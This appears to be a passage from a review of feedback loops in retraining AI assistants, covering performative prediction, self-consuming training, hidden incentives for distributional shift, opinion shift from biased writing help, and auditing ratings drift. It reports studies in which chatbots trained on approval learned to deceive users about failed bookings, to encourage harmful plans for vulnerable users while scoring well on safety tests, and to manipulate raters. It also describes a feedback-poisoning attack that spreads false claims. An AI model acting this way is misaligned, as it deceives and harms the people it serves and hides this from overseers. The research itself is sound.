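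*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar image experiment in which the simulated users' preferences also drifted towards what the model produced. Training only on the images users picked raised the share of aeroplanes from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, the same model shifted towards cats instead. When real photographs made up 90% of each round's data, all ten kinds of image stayed near 10%, whichever kind users initially preferred.

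When half the data was real photographs, the shares of the four kinds that Wei and colleagues wanted to protect fell to between 6% and 8%. When only a third was real photographs, but chosen to favour those four kinds, they kept shares of 8% to 11%. But under the choice rule, the simulated users were up to 148 times as likely to pick an image of the favoured kind as another, compared with 1.3 times in the running example, so the experiment gives little indication of how much fresh data an assistant would need.

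### Stable models and good models

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of when repeated retraining settles down and produces a good model. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let D(θ) be the data that people produce while a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining replaces θ with the parameters that have the lowest average loss on D(θ). Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of model:

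- A performatively stable model already has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces, so retraining doesn't change it.
- A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when one tests every candidate on the data that the candidate's own use would produce.

Their example of the difference is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of heads is 70% when the forecast is 50%, and that each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by a fifth of a point. If the model forecasts 70%, the true chance is 74%. Retraining changes the forecast to 74%, which raises the true chance to 74.8%. With further retraining, both settle at 75%, where the model is stable and its forecasts are correct.

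The optimal model forecasts 83%, although the coin then comes up heads only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A model can therefore reduce its loss by making people more predictable, which is not what most users want from an assistant.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

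ε < γ / L

Each round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from the stable model by at most εL/γ. Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far their distribution can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The earth mover's distance measures that movement as the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and L limits how fast its gradient can change. If εL/γ is a half, ten rounds reduce the distance from the stable model to less than a thousandth of its starting value.

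If the condition fails, retraining may go on forever. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is at least 50%, and crowd onto it otherwise. When the model forecasts a jam, the road stays empty. The model is then retrained to forecast no jam, and the jam returns. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), a stable model may not exist when people act on a threshold. Software that shows a suggestion only when the predicted chance of acceptance exceeds 25% uses such a threshold.

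The condition also requires the loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least γ. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the assumptions fails. The loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex in its parameters, so the theorem does not directly cover a language model.

Retraining can also converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together if the model has little influence on the data and the loss is well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining reliably converges to the only stable model, which has the highest possible loss on the data it produces.

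The running example has the same problem even without an unusual loss function. An assistant that makes only confident suggestions is stable, because every approved suggestion in its data is confident and so retraining doesn't change it. It helps 45% of the time. Retraining also wouldn't change an assistant that makes only careful suggestions, which would help 60% of the time, but if even one in a thousand of its suggestions were confident, it would start to drift toward confident suggestions.

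### Retraining with a stable signal

Perdomo and colleagues guarantee convergence only when the model's influence is small. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when it is large. He assumes that part of the outcome does not depend on the model, and calls this part the stable signal. In his example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. If f*(x) is the quality of video x and f(x) is the current prediction, then

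average watch time = α × f*(x) + β × f(x)

where α is the strength of the signal and β the strength of the feedback. Retraining on squared error, with a penalty δ × f(x)² that keeps predictions small, gives

next prediction = (α × f*(x) + β × f(x)) / (1 + δ)

If β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, the predictions converge to f*(x) multiplied by α/(1 + δ − β).

With α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and no penalty, the platform's own promotion accounts for 90% of what it measures, but its predictions still converge to quality. Suppose one video deserves 20 minutes of watching and another deserves 10, but the platform initially predicts the reverse. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after seven rounds the better video has the higher prediction.

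With β = 3 and no penalty, the predictions would grow without limit. A penalty of δ = 6 makes them settle at 2.5% of the true values. These predictions are far too low, but they still rank the better video first. Hardt therefore describes the predictions as keeping the direction of the signal but not its size, which is enough for a ranking. Rescaling the predictions after every round also works, however strong the positive feedback is.

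The result assumes that each round has unlimited data and finds the exact best fit. It also assumes that every kind of item stays in the data, although some may become rare, and that the feedback follows the formula or one of several extensions that Hardt works out.

In one extension, the strength of the feedback varies between items, which can make the ranking wrong. Suppose the stable signal is 6 points for careful suggestions and 4.5 for confident ones, and the feedback strength is 0.2 for careful suggestions and 0.5 for confident ones. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 7.5 and 9, so the confident suggestions rank first. With δ = 1, they settle at 3.3 and 3.0, so the careful suggestions rank first, because a penalty makes differences in feedback matter less.

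The least reliable assumption is that the stable signal represents quality. The proof requires only that the signal does not depend on the model. If users overrate confident suggestions no matter what the assistant does, that bias is part of the stable signal, and retraining will recover it along with quality.

Hardt applies the same idea to language models that train on a mixture of real text and their own output. If a fraction λ of the data comes from the latest model and the rest is real, each round multiplies the model's difference from the real data by λ. With 20% real text, about 11% of the initial difference remains after ten rounds.

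The share of real text may even shrink from round to round, provided the sum of the shares over all rounds is infinite. Progress is much slower if the company keeps all the old generated text. If 20% of each addition is real text, the difference then shrinks roughly as t^(−0.2), where t is the number of rounds, so reducing it to a quarter takes on the order of a thousand rounds.

In this model, nobody filters the generated text by approval. If the training data for the assistant in the running example were 80% its own unfiltered suggestions and 20% fresh, evenly mixed ones, the assistant would return to an even mix from any starting point. With filtering, it settles at 71%. Hardt's result is therefore good evidence that a model can safely learn from some of its own output, but it does not cover the case where a company keeps only what users liked.

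### Narrowing in recommender systems

Earlier research on recommender systems gave less hopeful results. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney and colleagues (2017) simulated systems that learn from choices their own recommendations influenced. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a simulation tool, describes the set-up. At every step, each user picks one item from a ranked list with some items mixed in at random. Users know only roughly how much they'll enjoy each item, and they give some positions in the list more attention than others. Comparing a system that trains once with one that keeps retraining isolates the effect of the feedback loop.

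Chaney and colleagues found that the loop made users behave more alike without a matching increase in benefit to them. People with similar tastes should get similar recommendations, but users became more alike than they would have if the recommendations had perfectly matched their preferences.

This does not contradict Hardt's theorem, which assumes unlimited data about every item. The simulated users could pay attention to only part of a list, so exposure bias affects items near the bottom, and retraining makes it worse.

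A simulation can show that a loop can narrow people's choices, but the size of the effect depends on how the programmers make the simulated users behave. Hardt lists recommendation among the areas where researchers fear that loops will amplify a model's behaviour, citing 2019 work by a different Jiang and colleagues. He also cites Mendler-Dünner and colleagues (2024) for the view that models have a large influence on real data. That influence makes narrowing possible but does not show that it has happened on a particular platform.

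### 127 simulated lives

The nightly training that Kongsilp tried in a simulated shop was part of a larger study. He followed small models through 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year, mostly in that shop, and compared five judges for deciding which of a day's attempts should become lessons for the night's training:

- The true outcome, meaning the shop's own score for the purchase.
- The user's stated verdict, which counted only explicit praise as success and never misread it.
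- The model itself, reviewing its own steps and what it had bought.
- The model itself, with the user's comments as well.
- A separate small model, which Kongsilp calls a "feedback sense", that read the user's reaction but never saw the result.

The first experiment left out the separate reader and added a model that did not learn. These are the average exam scores out of 100 after 14 days, from five lives each, except that one of the self-judging lives crashed.

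| Judge | Score on day 14 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 63 | 0.2 |
| User's stated verdict | 42 | 23 |
| Model alone | 27 | 12 |
| Model with user's comments | 23 | 17 |
| No learning | 14 | 2 |

The models that judged themselves did well at first. After a week, those without the user's comments averaged 55 and those with them averaged 45, but then all of them declined. Kongsilp ran five others, also with the user's comments, for a year. They peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5, while a model that learned from true outcomes finished the year at 61. None of the four ways of storing what the model learned stopped the decline, though some were designed to protect older lessons.

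Part of the gap may come from a difference in training. With every judge except the true outcome, the model got a second try at failed tasks and extra training on pairs of good and bad attempts. The models were also tiny, and larger ones may judge their own work better.

### When politeness became a lesson

The separate reader worked fairly well with a simulated user who reacted plainly. Kongsilp then introduced users who sometimes gave up politely and retrained the reader on a wider range of reactions. Two of the five lives still reached 55 and 57 by day 14. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.

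Each of those three had learned that night from one to three attempts that were politely abandoned but that the reader rated as successes. In one, a shopper wanted loafers and the model bought nothing. The shopper left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!", and the reader gave the attempt its highest score.

A single mistake could do so much damage because lives with a separate reader had at most six lessons on the first night. A model that learned not to buy then failed more tasks, received more polite give-ups, and learned from those too. Failed attempts made up at least 96% of what the three collapsed models learned from.

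In these experiments, "collapse" means mostly ceasing to press the buy button. Models that collapsed bought something in 4% of exam tasks, compared with 19% before any training. A few examples can teach or undo the habit of pressing the button, so an assistant whose skill consists of many separate abilities might not fail so suddenly.

Across 97 lives of 14 days each, models with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Without the lives that learned from true outcomes, the correlation is −0.61. Kongsilp acknowledges that the relationship is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures to learn from.

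The first night is a better comparison because all the models began at about the same level. Of the 20 lives with a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Among the other 13, the only one to end below 28 had never learned anything. Kongsilp did not assign the failed lessons at random, but the difference is large and the mechanism is plausible.

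### Clean lessons and thanked failures

For the next experiment, Kongsilp built a reader that first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored it if not. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the previous reader. But he had built it after seeing the earlier failure, and its instructions included an example almost identical to the loafers shopper's farewell, so the improvement might be smaller with other users.

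Four of the five models that used the new reader scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 achieved with true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from one example of giving up. When Kongsilp extended the runs to 60 days, the other four fell to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of the examples they learned from were failures.

These models learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 for those that used true outcomes. That scarcity may explain why their gains faded, although models in an earlier experiment kept their gains for two weeks while learning from even fewer attempts. Kongsilp proposes limiting a model that uses true outcomes to learning from two attempts a day, which would show whether scarcity alone causes the fade. Until someone runs that test, a company that filters its ratings strictly cannot assume that clean data will keep its assistant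 from getting worse.

The last experiment was the customer-service one mentioned earlier, in which customers could not see the result and 80% of the training examples were failures that customers had thanked the agent for. For example, one customer asked to cancel several flights and thanked an agent that had not completed the task. Over 30 days, models with 1.7 billion parameters went from completing 23% of all evaluation tasks to 4%. On airline tasks, which they trained on every day, their completion rate fell from 25% to 2%.

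Models of the same size that learned only from real successes also got worse overall, from 23% to 13%. With three runs for each judge, the difference between final scores of 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference on airline tasks was clear, since all three models that learned from real successes reached 35% there.

About three quarters of the correct lessons came from airline tasks, because the models succeeded at those more often than at the retail tasks they also practised. Their score on telecom tasks, which they never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. Keeping only successes can therefore make an assistant specialise in what it already does well, even when every success is real.

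## When the assistant changes the people who rate it

Most of the retraining experiments above changed only the assistant and kept the simulated users as they were, but real users change. An assistant can therefore win more approval by changing how people rate, or who stays to rate, without making better suggestions. In an invented example, 100 lenient users approve 75% of an assistant's suggestions and 100 strict users approve 40%, for an average of 57.5%. With the same suggestions, average approval rises to 63.3% if half the strict users stop using the assistant, and to 66.3% if they all stay but half of them start rating like the lenient users.

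*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for cases in which an algorithm's behaviour changes the data it later receives. The shift can be in who uses a system or in what those users want, and it isn't necessarily bad. A good collision alarm changes its own data because drivers who hear it crash less often. The shift is a problem when a system improves its score by changing people, but its designers wanted it to serve those people as they were.

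Training produces this behaviour only if the learning algorithm responds to the benefit. A news site would predict clicks more accurately if its least predictable readers left, so there is an incentive to drive them away. But an algorithm that never connects its recommendations with later changes in the readership won't learn to do so. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden and found that adding meta-learning can reveal it.

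### A test for hidden incentives

They built two very simple tasks, which they call unit tests after the small checks that programmers run on single parts of a program. In one of them, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its previous choice:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −0.5 |

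Defecting earns the learner half a point more now than cooperating would, whatever it did last time, but lowers its next score by a full point. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperating is like an assistant giving up some approval today to make its user easier to please tomorrow. Krueger and colleagues wanted a learner that considers only the present, so a learner passes this test by defecting.

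An ordinary policy-gradient learner passes if it counts only the current reward. Its updates never credit an action with the next step's reward, so defecting always looks better.

The team then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes every learner's settings, such as the size of each training step. It ranks the learners by their reward on the last step of the interval. A learner that has been cooperating gets about 0 on that step and one that has been defecting gets about −0.5, so the outer loop tends to copy the cooperators. With large populations, the learners often failed the test, although the rewards had not changed and each learner still optimized only its immediate reward. Comparing them more often also led to more failures.

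In the other test, the learner predicts two random numbers that are both zero on average, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error on the current step and removes all of the other number's variance on the next. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not use this strategy, while those trained with population-based training often did.

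An algorithm can fail even without looking ahead. Population-based training sometimes rewarded cooperation when it compared the learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward includes the benefit of that earlier choice. They found the same problem in Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience. It failed in 10 of 30 runs without an outer loop, but only from a starting point they had chosen to make failure possible.

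A company can create an outer loop like this without any meta-learning software. For example, it might give two versions of an assistant to separate groups of users for three months, then keep the version with higher approval in the final week. That comparison favors a version that drove away its strict users or taught its group to expect less, even if it trained only on immediate reactions. The two-level systems described earlier carry the same risk if their outer target is later approval.

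### Moving learners between users

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They run several learners in separate copies of the environment and move each learner to another copy after every step. If a learner gives up immediate reward for a later benefit, that benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the first learner gains no advantage when the outer loop compares them.

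In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. The worst exception was a population of ten learners compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. For an assistant, context swapping would mean regularly moving users between versions, so a version that lowered its users' standards would help its rivals as much as itself. Swapping would also remove the credit for good long-term effects, such as teaching someone to program.

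The remedy did not work in a more complicated simulation, a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, a recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the reader clicks on something. Seeing an article at the top always makes that type of reader more interested in that type of article. Readers also become more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interests them.

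The recommender was trained only to predict clicks. When the team added population-based training, with 20 recommenders compared by accuracy every ten steps, predictions improved faster. Readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the audience narrowed sooner, typically to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. At the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive.

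The programmers designed the readers in this simulation to change, so it can show only how much the outer loop adds. The result also depended on starting with roughly equal numbers of each reader type and on letting the audience change faster than individual interests.

Context swapping made ordinary recommenders learn less well and did not noticeably reduce the changes under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the audiences in the different copies drift apart, so the best recommendations for one no longer suit another. Users of a personalised assistant differ from the start, which would probably cause the same problem.

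### Chatbots that learn whom to mislead

Later work has looked for the incentive in more realistic systems. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Carroll and others and a 2023 study by Kasirzadeh and Evans as evidence of this incentive in recommender systems. Its experiments used Llama 3 8B, a chatbot that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and the researchers then trained it with KTO, using the best-rated conversations as approved examples and the worst-rated as rejected ones. The updated chatbot started the next round.

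Other language models played the users in four situations:

- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted support for a harmful plan and rated the chatbot highly if they got it.
- In a booking service, the booking failed, but the users could not see the error message.
- In conversations about whether to try something harmful, users who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.
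- In political conversations, users liked the chatbot to agree with them.

The chatbot learned harmful behaviour in all four situations, often within a few rounds. It encouraged dangerous plans, reported bookings that had not gone through, left out risks and endorsed extreme opinions. Only the advice about trying something new clearly changes the rater, because the user acts on it and then judges the rest of the conversation more favourably. In the other situations, the chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses its users already had.

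Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations reward harmful answers. The chatbot could see notes about each user's history and character, similar to the memory feature of a commercial assistant. It learned to give harmful answers to the vulnerable 2% and behaved normally with everyone else. In one example, two users sent the same message about losing their temper. The chatbot helped the user whose notes suggested independence to control his anger, but encouraged the anger of the user whose notes suggested gullibility.

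The sensible ratings of the other 98% did not prevent this, because the chatbot could learn different behaviour for different users. If harmful answers raised approval among the vulnerable 2% from 40% to 90%, average approval would rise by only one percentage point, and a company would see a small improvement with no complaints. In further tests where half the users were vulnerable, the chatbot could also identify them by unrelated traits, by small differences in their first messages, or by how they replied, though somewhat less accurately in some of these cases.

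The team added examples from two public safety datasets to every round. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it did make the chatbot look safer. On a standard sycophancy test, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.14, and the one trained on therapy-like conversations with safety data scored 0.06. The model that targeted 2% of its users scored 0.13, so the test did not reveal the problem.

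Filtering worked better but not reliably. GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and kept harmful ones out of the approved examples. With the filter, the booking service's chatbot stopped inventing successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead. In the therapy-like and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline ones.

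Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users; training on real ones would have been costly and ethically difficult. The researchers designed the kinds of feedback these users gave, so the experiment shows what training can do if a few people give such feedback, but not how common those people are. They also tried to reward effects up to ten turns later, but training became unstable and the chatbot did not become significantly more harmful. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about slow influence over weeks or months, where an outer loop would matter most.

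### How suggestions change real people's opinions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant's bias affected both the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions the writers reported in a survey afterwards. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), participants were twice as likely to write in agreement with the assistant, and most did not notice its bias.

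A larger study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Its abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, describes two experiments with 2,582 people, both preregistered (the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data). Participants wrote about contested issues, including the death penalty and felons' voting rights, with an assistant that offered biased completions. Their opinions again moved towards the assistant's. The only available figure for the size of the shift is about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. It comes from a news aggregator, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

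This is good evidence that the effect extends beyond one topic, but it is not an independent replication. Jakesch was a co-author, and Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes the study as an extension of his project. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also had a stronger effect than ready-written arguments. The researchers attribute this to people expressing the biased assistant's view themselves when they write with it, which can change what they believe.

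Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. A warning may work better when people know that someone is trying to persuade them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which had instructions to change their minds. Some first read that its training data favoured the party they opposed, which made ChatGPT less persuasive to them. People who accept an autocomplete suggestion may not think of it as an argument to resist.

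AI can also influence judgements unrelated to politics. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When its answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Working with the AI also made their own judgements more biased. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports a similar effect in a simulated medical task, in which people kept making a biased system's errors after they stopped receiving its help.

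In the writing experiments, researchers chose the assistant's bias, and nobody trained an assistant on the changed opinions. These experiments provide evidence that suggestions can change the people who rate them, and the simulations do the same for the claim that training can exploit such a change. Researchers did not, in any experiment described here, let an assistant learn from real people while its suggestions altered their standards.

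People's standards can also rise, which lowers approval. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes in which people compared answers from two anonymous chatbots and could declare both bad. For pairs of models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes on English prompts rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month and averaged 17% overall. The share also rose in every other language with enough votes, and changes to the site's interface did not explain the trend. People may have become used to better chatbots, although harder questions or a different mix of visitors could also contribute. With any of these causes, an assistant whose approval stays level may be improving.

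### Which version of a person should judge

If an assistant changes what someone wants, the company has to decide whether to count the person's ratings from before the change or after it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) expresses this by making the reward depend on the person's state of mind, θ. R_θ(s, a) represents how a person in that state of mind would judge action a in situation s. Ordinary training leaves out θ, which amounts to assuming that people's judgements never change.

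Their example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If an assistant shows him some anyway, he gives it a reward of −100. But the material turns him into a believer, and he then gives a reward of 100 each time he sees more. Over three steps the assistant receives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, more than it would have earned by leaving him alone. Bob would have objected to this at the start, but by the end he would want it to continue.

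Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of who should judge. Each has a fault:

| Judge each action by | Main fault |
|---|---|
| The person at that moment | It can pay to turn people into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so any change that ends in satisfaction is acceptable |
| The person at the start | The person can no longer change their mind, and may end up unhappy with what they once wanted |
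| The person as they would have become without the assistant | An assistant gets no credit for helping someone to better views than they would have reached alone |
| The person at that moment, with any influence forbidden | Often the assistant can do nothing at all |
| The person's next reaction only | Influence that works immediately still pays, and later harm is invisible |
| One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to make that choice, and pursuing it can still change the person |
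| Every version of the person, who must all prefer the assistant to no assistant | If the versions disagree strongly, the assistant can again do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that judging an assistant by what a person wanted at the start can harm that person. Derek longs to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there after he has come to hate it.

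After-the-fact ratings are closest to judging by the person at the end, because the rater has already read the suggestion and it may have changed what they want as well as what they believe. This also makes the unit tests less reassuring. In those tests, a learner that considered only the present ignored the incentive, but the benefit of influence arrived a step later. With an assistant, a single answer can persuade the user before they rate it, so the benefit can arrive immediately.

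Carroll and colleagues do not think any single time horizon solves the problem. A short horizon makes slow influence less likely to increase the assistant's reward. They prove that in a simple model with two states of mind, changing the person becomes the best strategy over a long enough horizon if the changed person gives sufficiently higher rewards on average. But a short horizon also prevents an assistant from learning plans that take many steps, and it leaves out the bad effects that influence has later. For example, a misleading headline gets a click but loses the reader's trust over time. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

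The same difficulty affects ratings that arrive after the outcome is known. Bob's verdict, unlike a television's resolution, can change while the company waits for it, and waiting gives the assistant more time to change it. Better information can't settle the question, because Bob may agree with his earlier self on every fact about the assistant's behaviour and still want something different.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that no perfect rule exists. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, usually in ways both find acceptable, without a theory of whose wishes should count. A company therefore cannot determine the right answer from the ratings. It has to decide which kinds of influence it considers legitimate and then check for the others.

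### Users who rate in order to change the assistant

Some people use ratings to influence the assistant rather than to report what they think. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could change a model for everyone with only prompts and votes. Such a user cannot write the model's answers, but can prompt it to produce a false claim some of the time and approve the claim whenever it appears. This can add examples of the claim to the company's training data.

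The team mixed ratings of this kind with ordinary feedback and trained open models with 7 billion parameters, mainly using KTO. In the standard experiment, 200 of 2,000 ratings were malicious. Given a false description of an invented animal and a correct denial that it exists, the model chose the false description 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterward, depending on how the user had worded the prompts. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that relied on such tests would have missed these changes.

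The attack had less effect on open-ended questions. With up to 5,000 ratings, up to 40% of them malicious, the model still answered questions about invented facts and false news much as before. In a preliminary run with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, it repeated the promoted claims in 16% of its answers. Insecure code was easier to promote, and appeared in 60% of the model's solutions after the standard experiment. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training can strengthen a model's existing habits more easily than it can teach new facts. The attack was also weaker with DPO, after which the model gave the false claim in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones.

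The attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings, not their share of all ratings. Even with 10,000 ordinary ratings for every 100 malicious ones, the model still chose the false financial claim 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues' explanation is that the malicious ratings all favor the false claim, and the ordinary ratings don't contradict it because they concern other subjects.

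That result comes from multiple-choice questions with a high starting rate, and 10,000 ratings is tiny compared with what a popular product collects. Commercial systems may also have protections that researchers cannot examine. The experiment shows a weakness in the training method, but not that one person could easily change how a major assistant behaves.

Hillel and colleagues call for companies to audit user feedback, clean it before training and develop learning methods that are harder to manipulate. They contacted major providers about the problem but did not test any of these defences. A limit on how many ratings each account can contribute would hinder a lone user, but not a coordinated group. Spotting individual malicious votes is harder, because they come through the same button as honest ones and break no rule of the interface.

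## Detecting and correcting drift in the ratings

Approval can rise because training exploited a weakness in the ratings, because the users changed, or because some of them voted in bad faith. A company that looks only at approval can't tell any of these from a real improvement, so it needs evidence that doesn't come from the ratings.

Drift is a change in the relation between approval and true quality from one model version to another. If the bias is constant, with users overrating every version by five percentage points, the company can subtract five points each time, and it can rank the versions correctly even without the correction. With drift, a correction that was right for one version is wrong for the next.

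Ratings can drift even when users don't change how they rate. In the running example, the gap between approval and true help grows from 5 points to 20 as retraining moves the assistant from an even mix to only confident suggestions.

### Auditing each version

The most direct way to find drift is to audit a random sample of each version's suggestions. The sample has to come from every suggestion the assistant showed, including those nobody complained about.

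Small audits reveal only large changes. A company would need about 39,000 audits of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point fall between successive versions. About 900 audits of each would be enough to detect the 6.5-point fall over ten rounds of retraining in the running example, so it makes sense to compare each version with a much older one as well as with its predecessor.

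A company can often manage with fewer audits if it compares the quality of suggestions that got the same rating. In the running example, 83% of approved suggestions help at the start, but only 71% do after ten rounds. Auditing about 200 approved suggestions from each version would usually be enough to detect this drop. To learn whether users have also begun to reject more good suggestions, the company would have to audit rejected ones too.

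Auditors can become stricter or more lenient over time, just as users can. If they judge old and new suggestions together, without knowing which version made them, a change in their standards affects both equally.

The requests can change as well. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which the better model looks worse. Two models each help 100 people with a routine email, and a reply counts as a success if the person copies it. Both models succeed 90% of the time, but the old one's replies are mostly generic and the new one's are mostly excellent. People who get an excellent reply come back with a harder request, such as a message raising a concern about their team's direction. In the second round, the new model gets 80 hard requests and 10 routine ones, while the old model gets 10 hard and 80 routine. The new model is just as good at routine requests and succeeds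 on 70% of hard ones, compared with 30% for the old model. Yet its overall success rate in that round is 72%, while the old model's is 83%.

The same effect can make a worse model score higher, because an assistant that steers people towards easy requests will succeed more often without answering any request better. Li proves that an ordinary live experiment measures each model on the requests it attracts, whereas a test on stored requests compares both models on the same ones. The two methods are sure to agree on which model is better only if the better model's lead on the same requests is large enough, given how much the requests shift and how unevenly the new model performs across them.

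A company can look for this problem by sorting its audits by type of request. It can also have every version answer one fixed set of requests, much as Cursor does when it tests Composer before each release.

### Keeping some users on an older model

An audit can show that suggestions have become worse, but not that the assistant has changed the people who rate them. To check for that, a company can keep a few per cent of its users, chosen at random and called a holdout, on an older model for months.

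After six months, both groups could rate the same set of suggestions without knowing where they came from. Suppose the new model's users approve 66% of them and the holdout approves 58%. Because the company assigned users to models at random, the 8-point difference, apart from sampling error, must come from what happened after the assignment. Either the new model made its users easier to please or it drove away the strict ones. The company can check for the latter by counting who left each group.

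*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most industry experiments last two weeks or less, and in some of the longer ones the early result reversed. Facebook, for example, used fewer of its content-quality measures to rank posts for a random group of users. These users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, people watched 0.5% less than the comparison group after three weeks, but more after three months.

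The experts considered such reversals rare. In an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, the two-week and two-month results led to the same decision 95% of the time. However, reversals were more common in a few areas, including changes to content quality, such as adding clickbait. Making an assistant more flattering is closer to that kind of change than to redesigning a menu. The experiments also measured how much people used a product, so they would not detect harm from a change that kept people using the product.

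Published long holdouts for AI assistants are hard to find. Most of Microsoft's experiments with Copilot ran for at least a week, and the longest ran for two. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (2026) is closer in design. It describes an AI system that managed messages to inactive users of an app, while a random tenth of about 8.8 million people kept getting the usual messages. But the study can't show whether ratings drift, because the holdout had no older model to compare with the new one and the main measures were days of activity.

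A holdout works only if the old model stays unchanged. If the company keeps training it on ratings from the new model's users, both groups will drift together. The new model will also change during the experiment, as Sigerson and colleagues point out about long experiments in general. After a year, the difference between the groups reflects a series of releases and doesn't show which one caused the drift. The comparison is still useful for finding drift that builds up slowly.

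### Correcting the ratings with a few audits

Audits are expensive and ratings cost almost nothing, so it would be useful to combine them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. Here a user's rating serves as the prediction, and the audit supplies the trusted measurement:

estimated quality = average rating of the unaudited suggestions − (average rating − average quality, both among the audited ones)

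Suppose 10,000 suggestions average 64% approval, and 200 audited ones average 65% approval and 46% quality. Approval exceeds quality by 19 points in the audited sample, so the estimated quality of all 10,000 is 64 − 19, or 45%. This is slightly below the 46% from the audits alone because the audited suggestions happened to have slightly higher approval than the rest.

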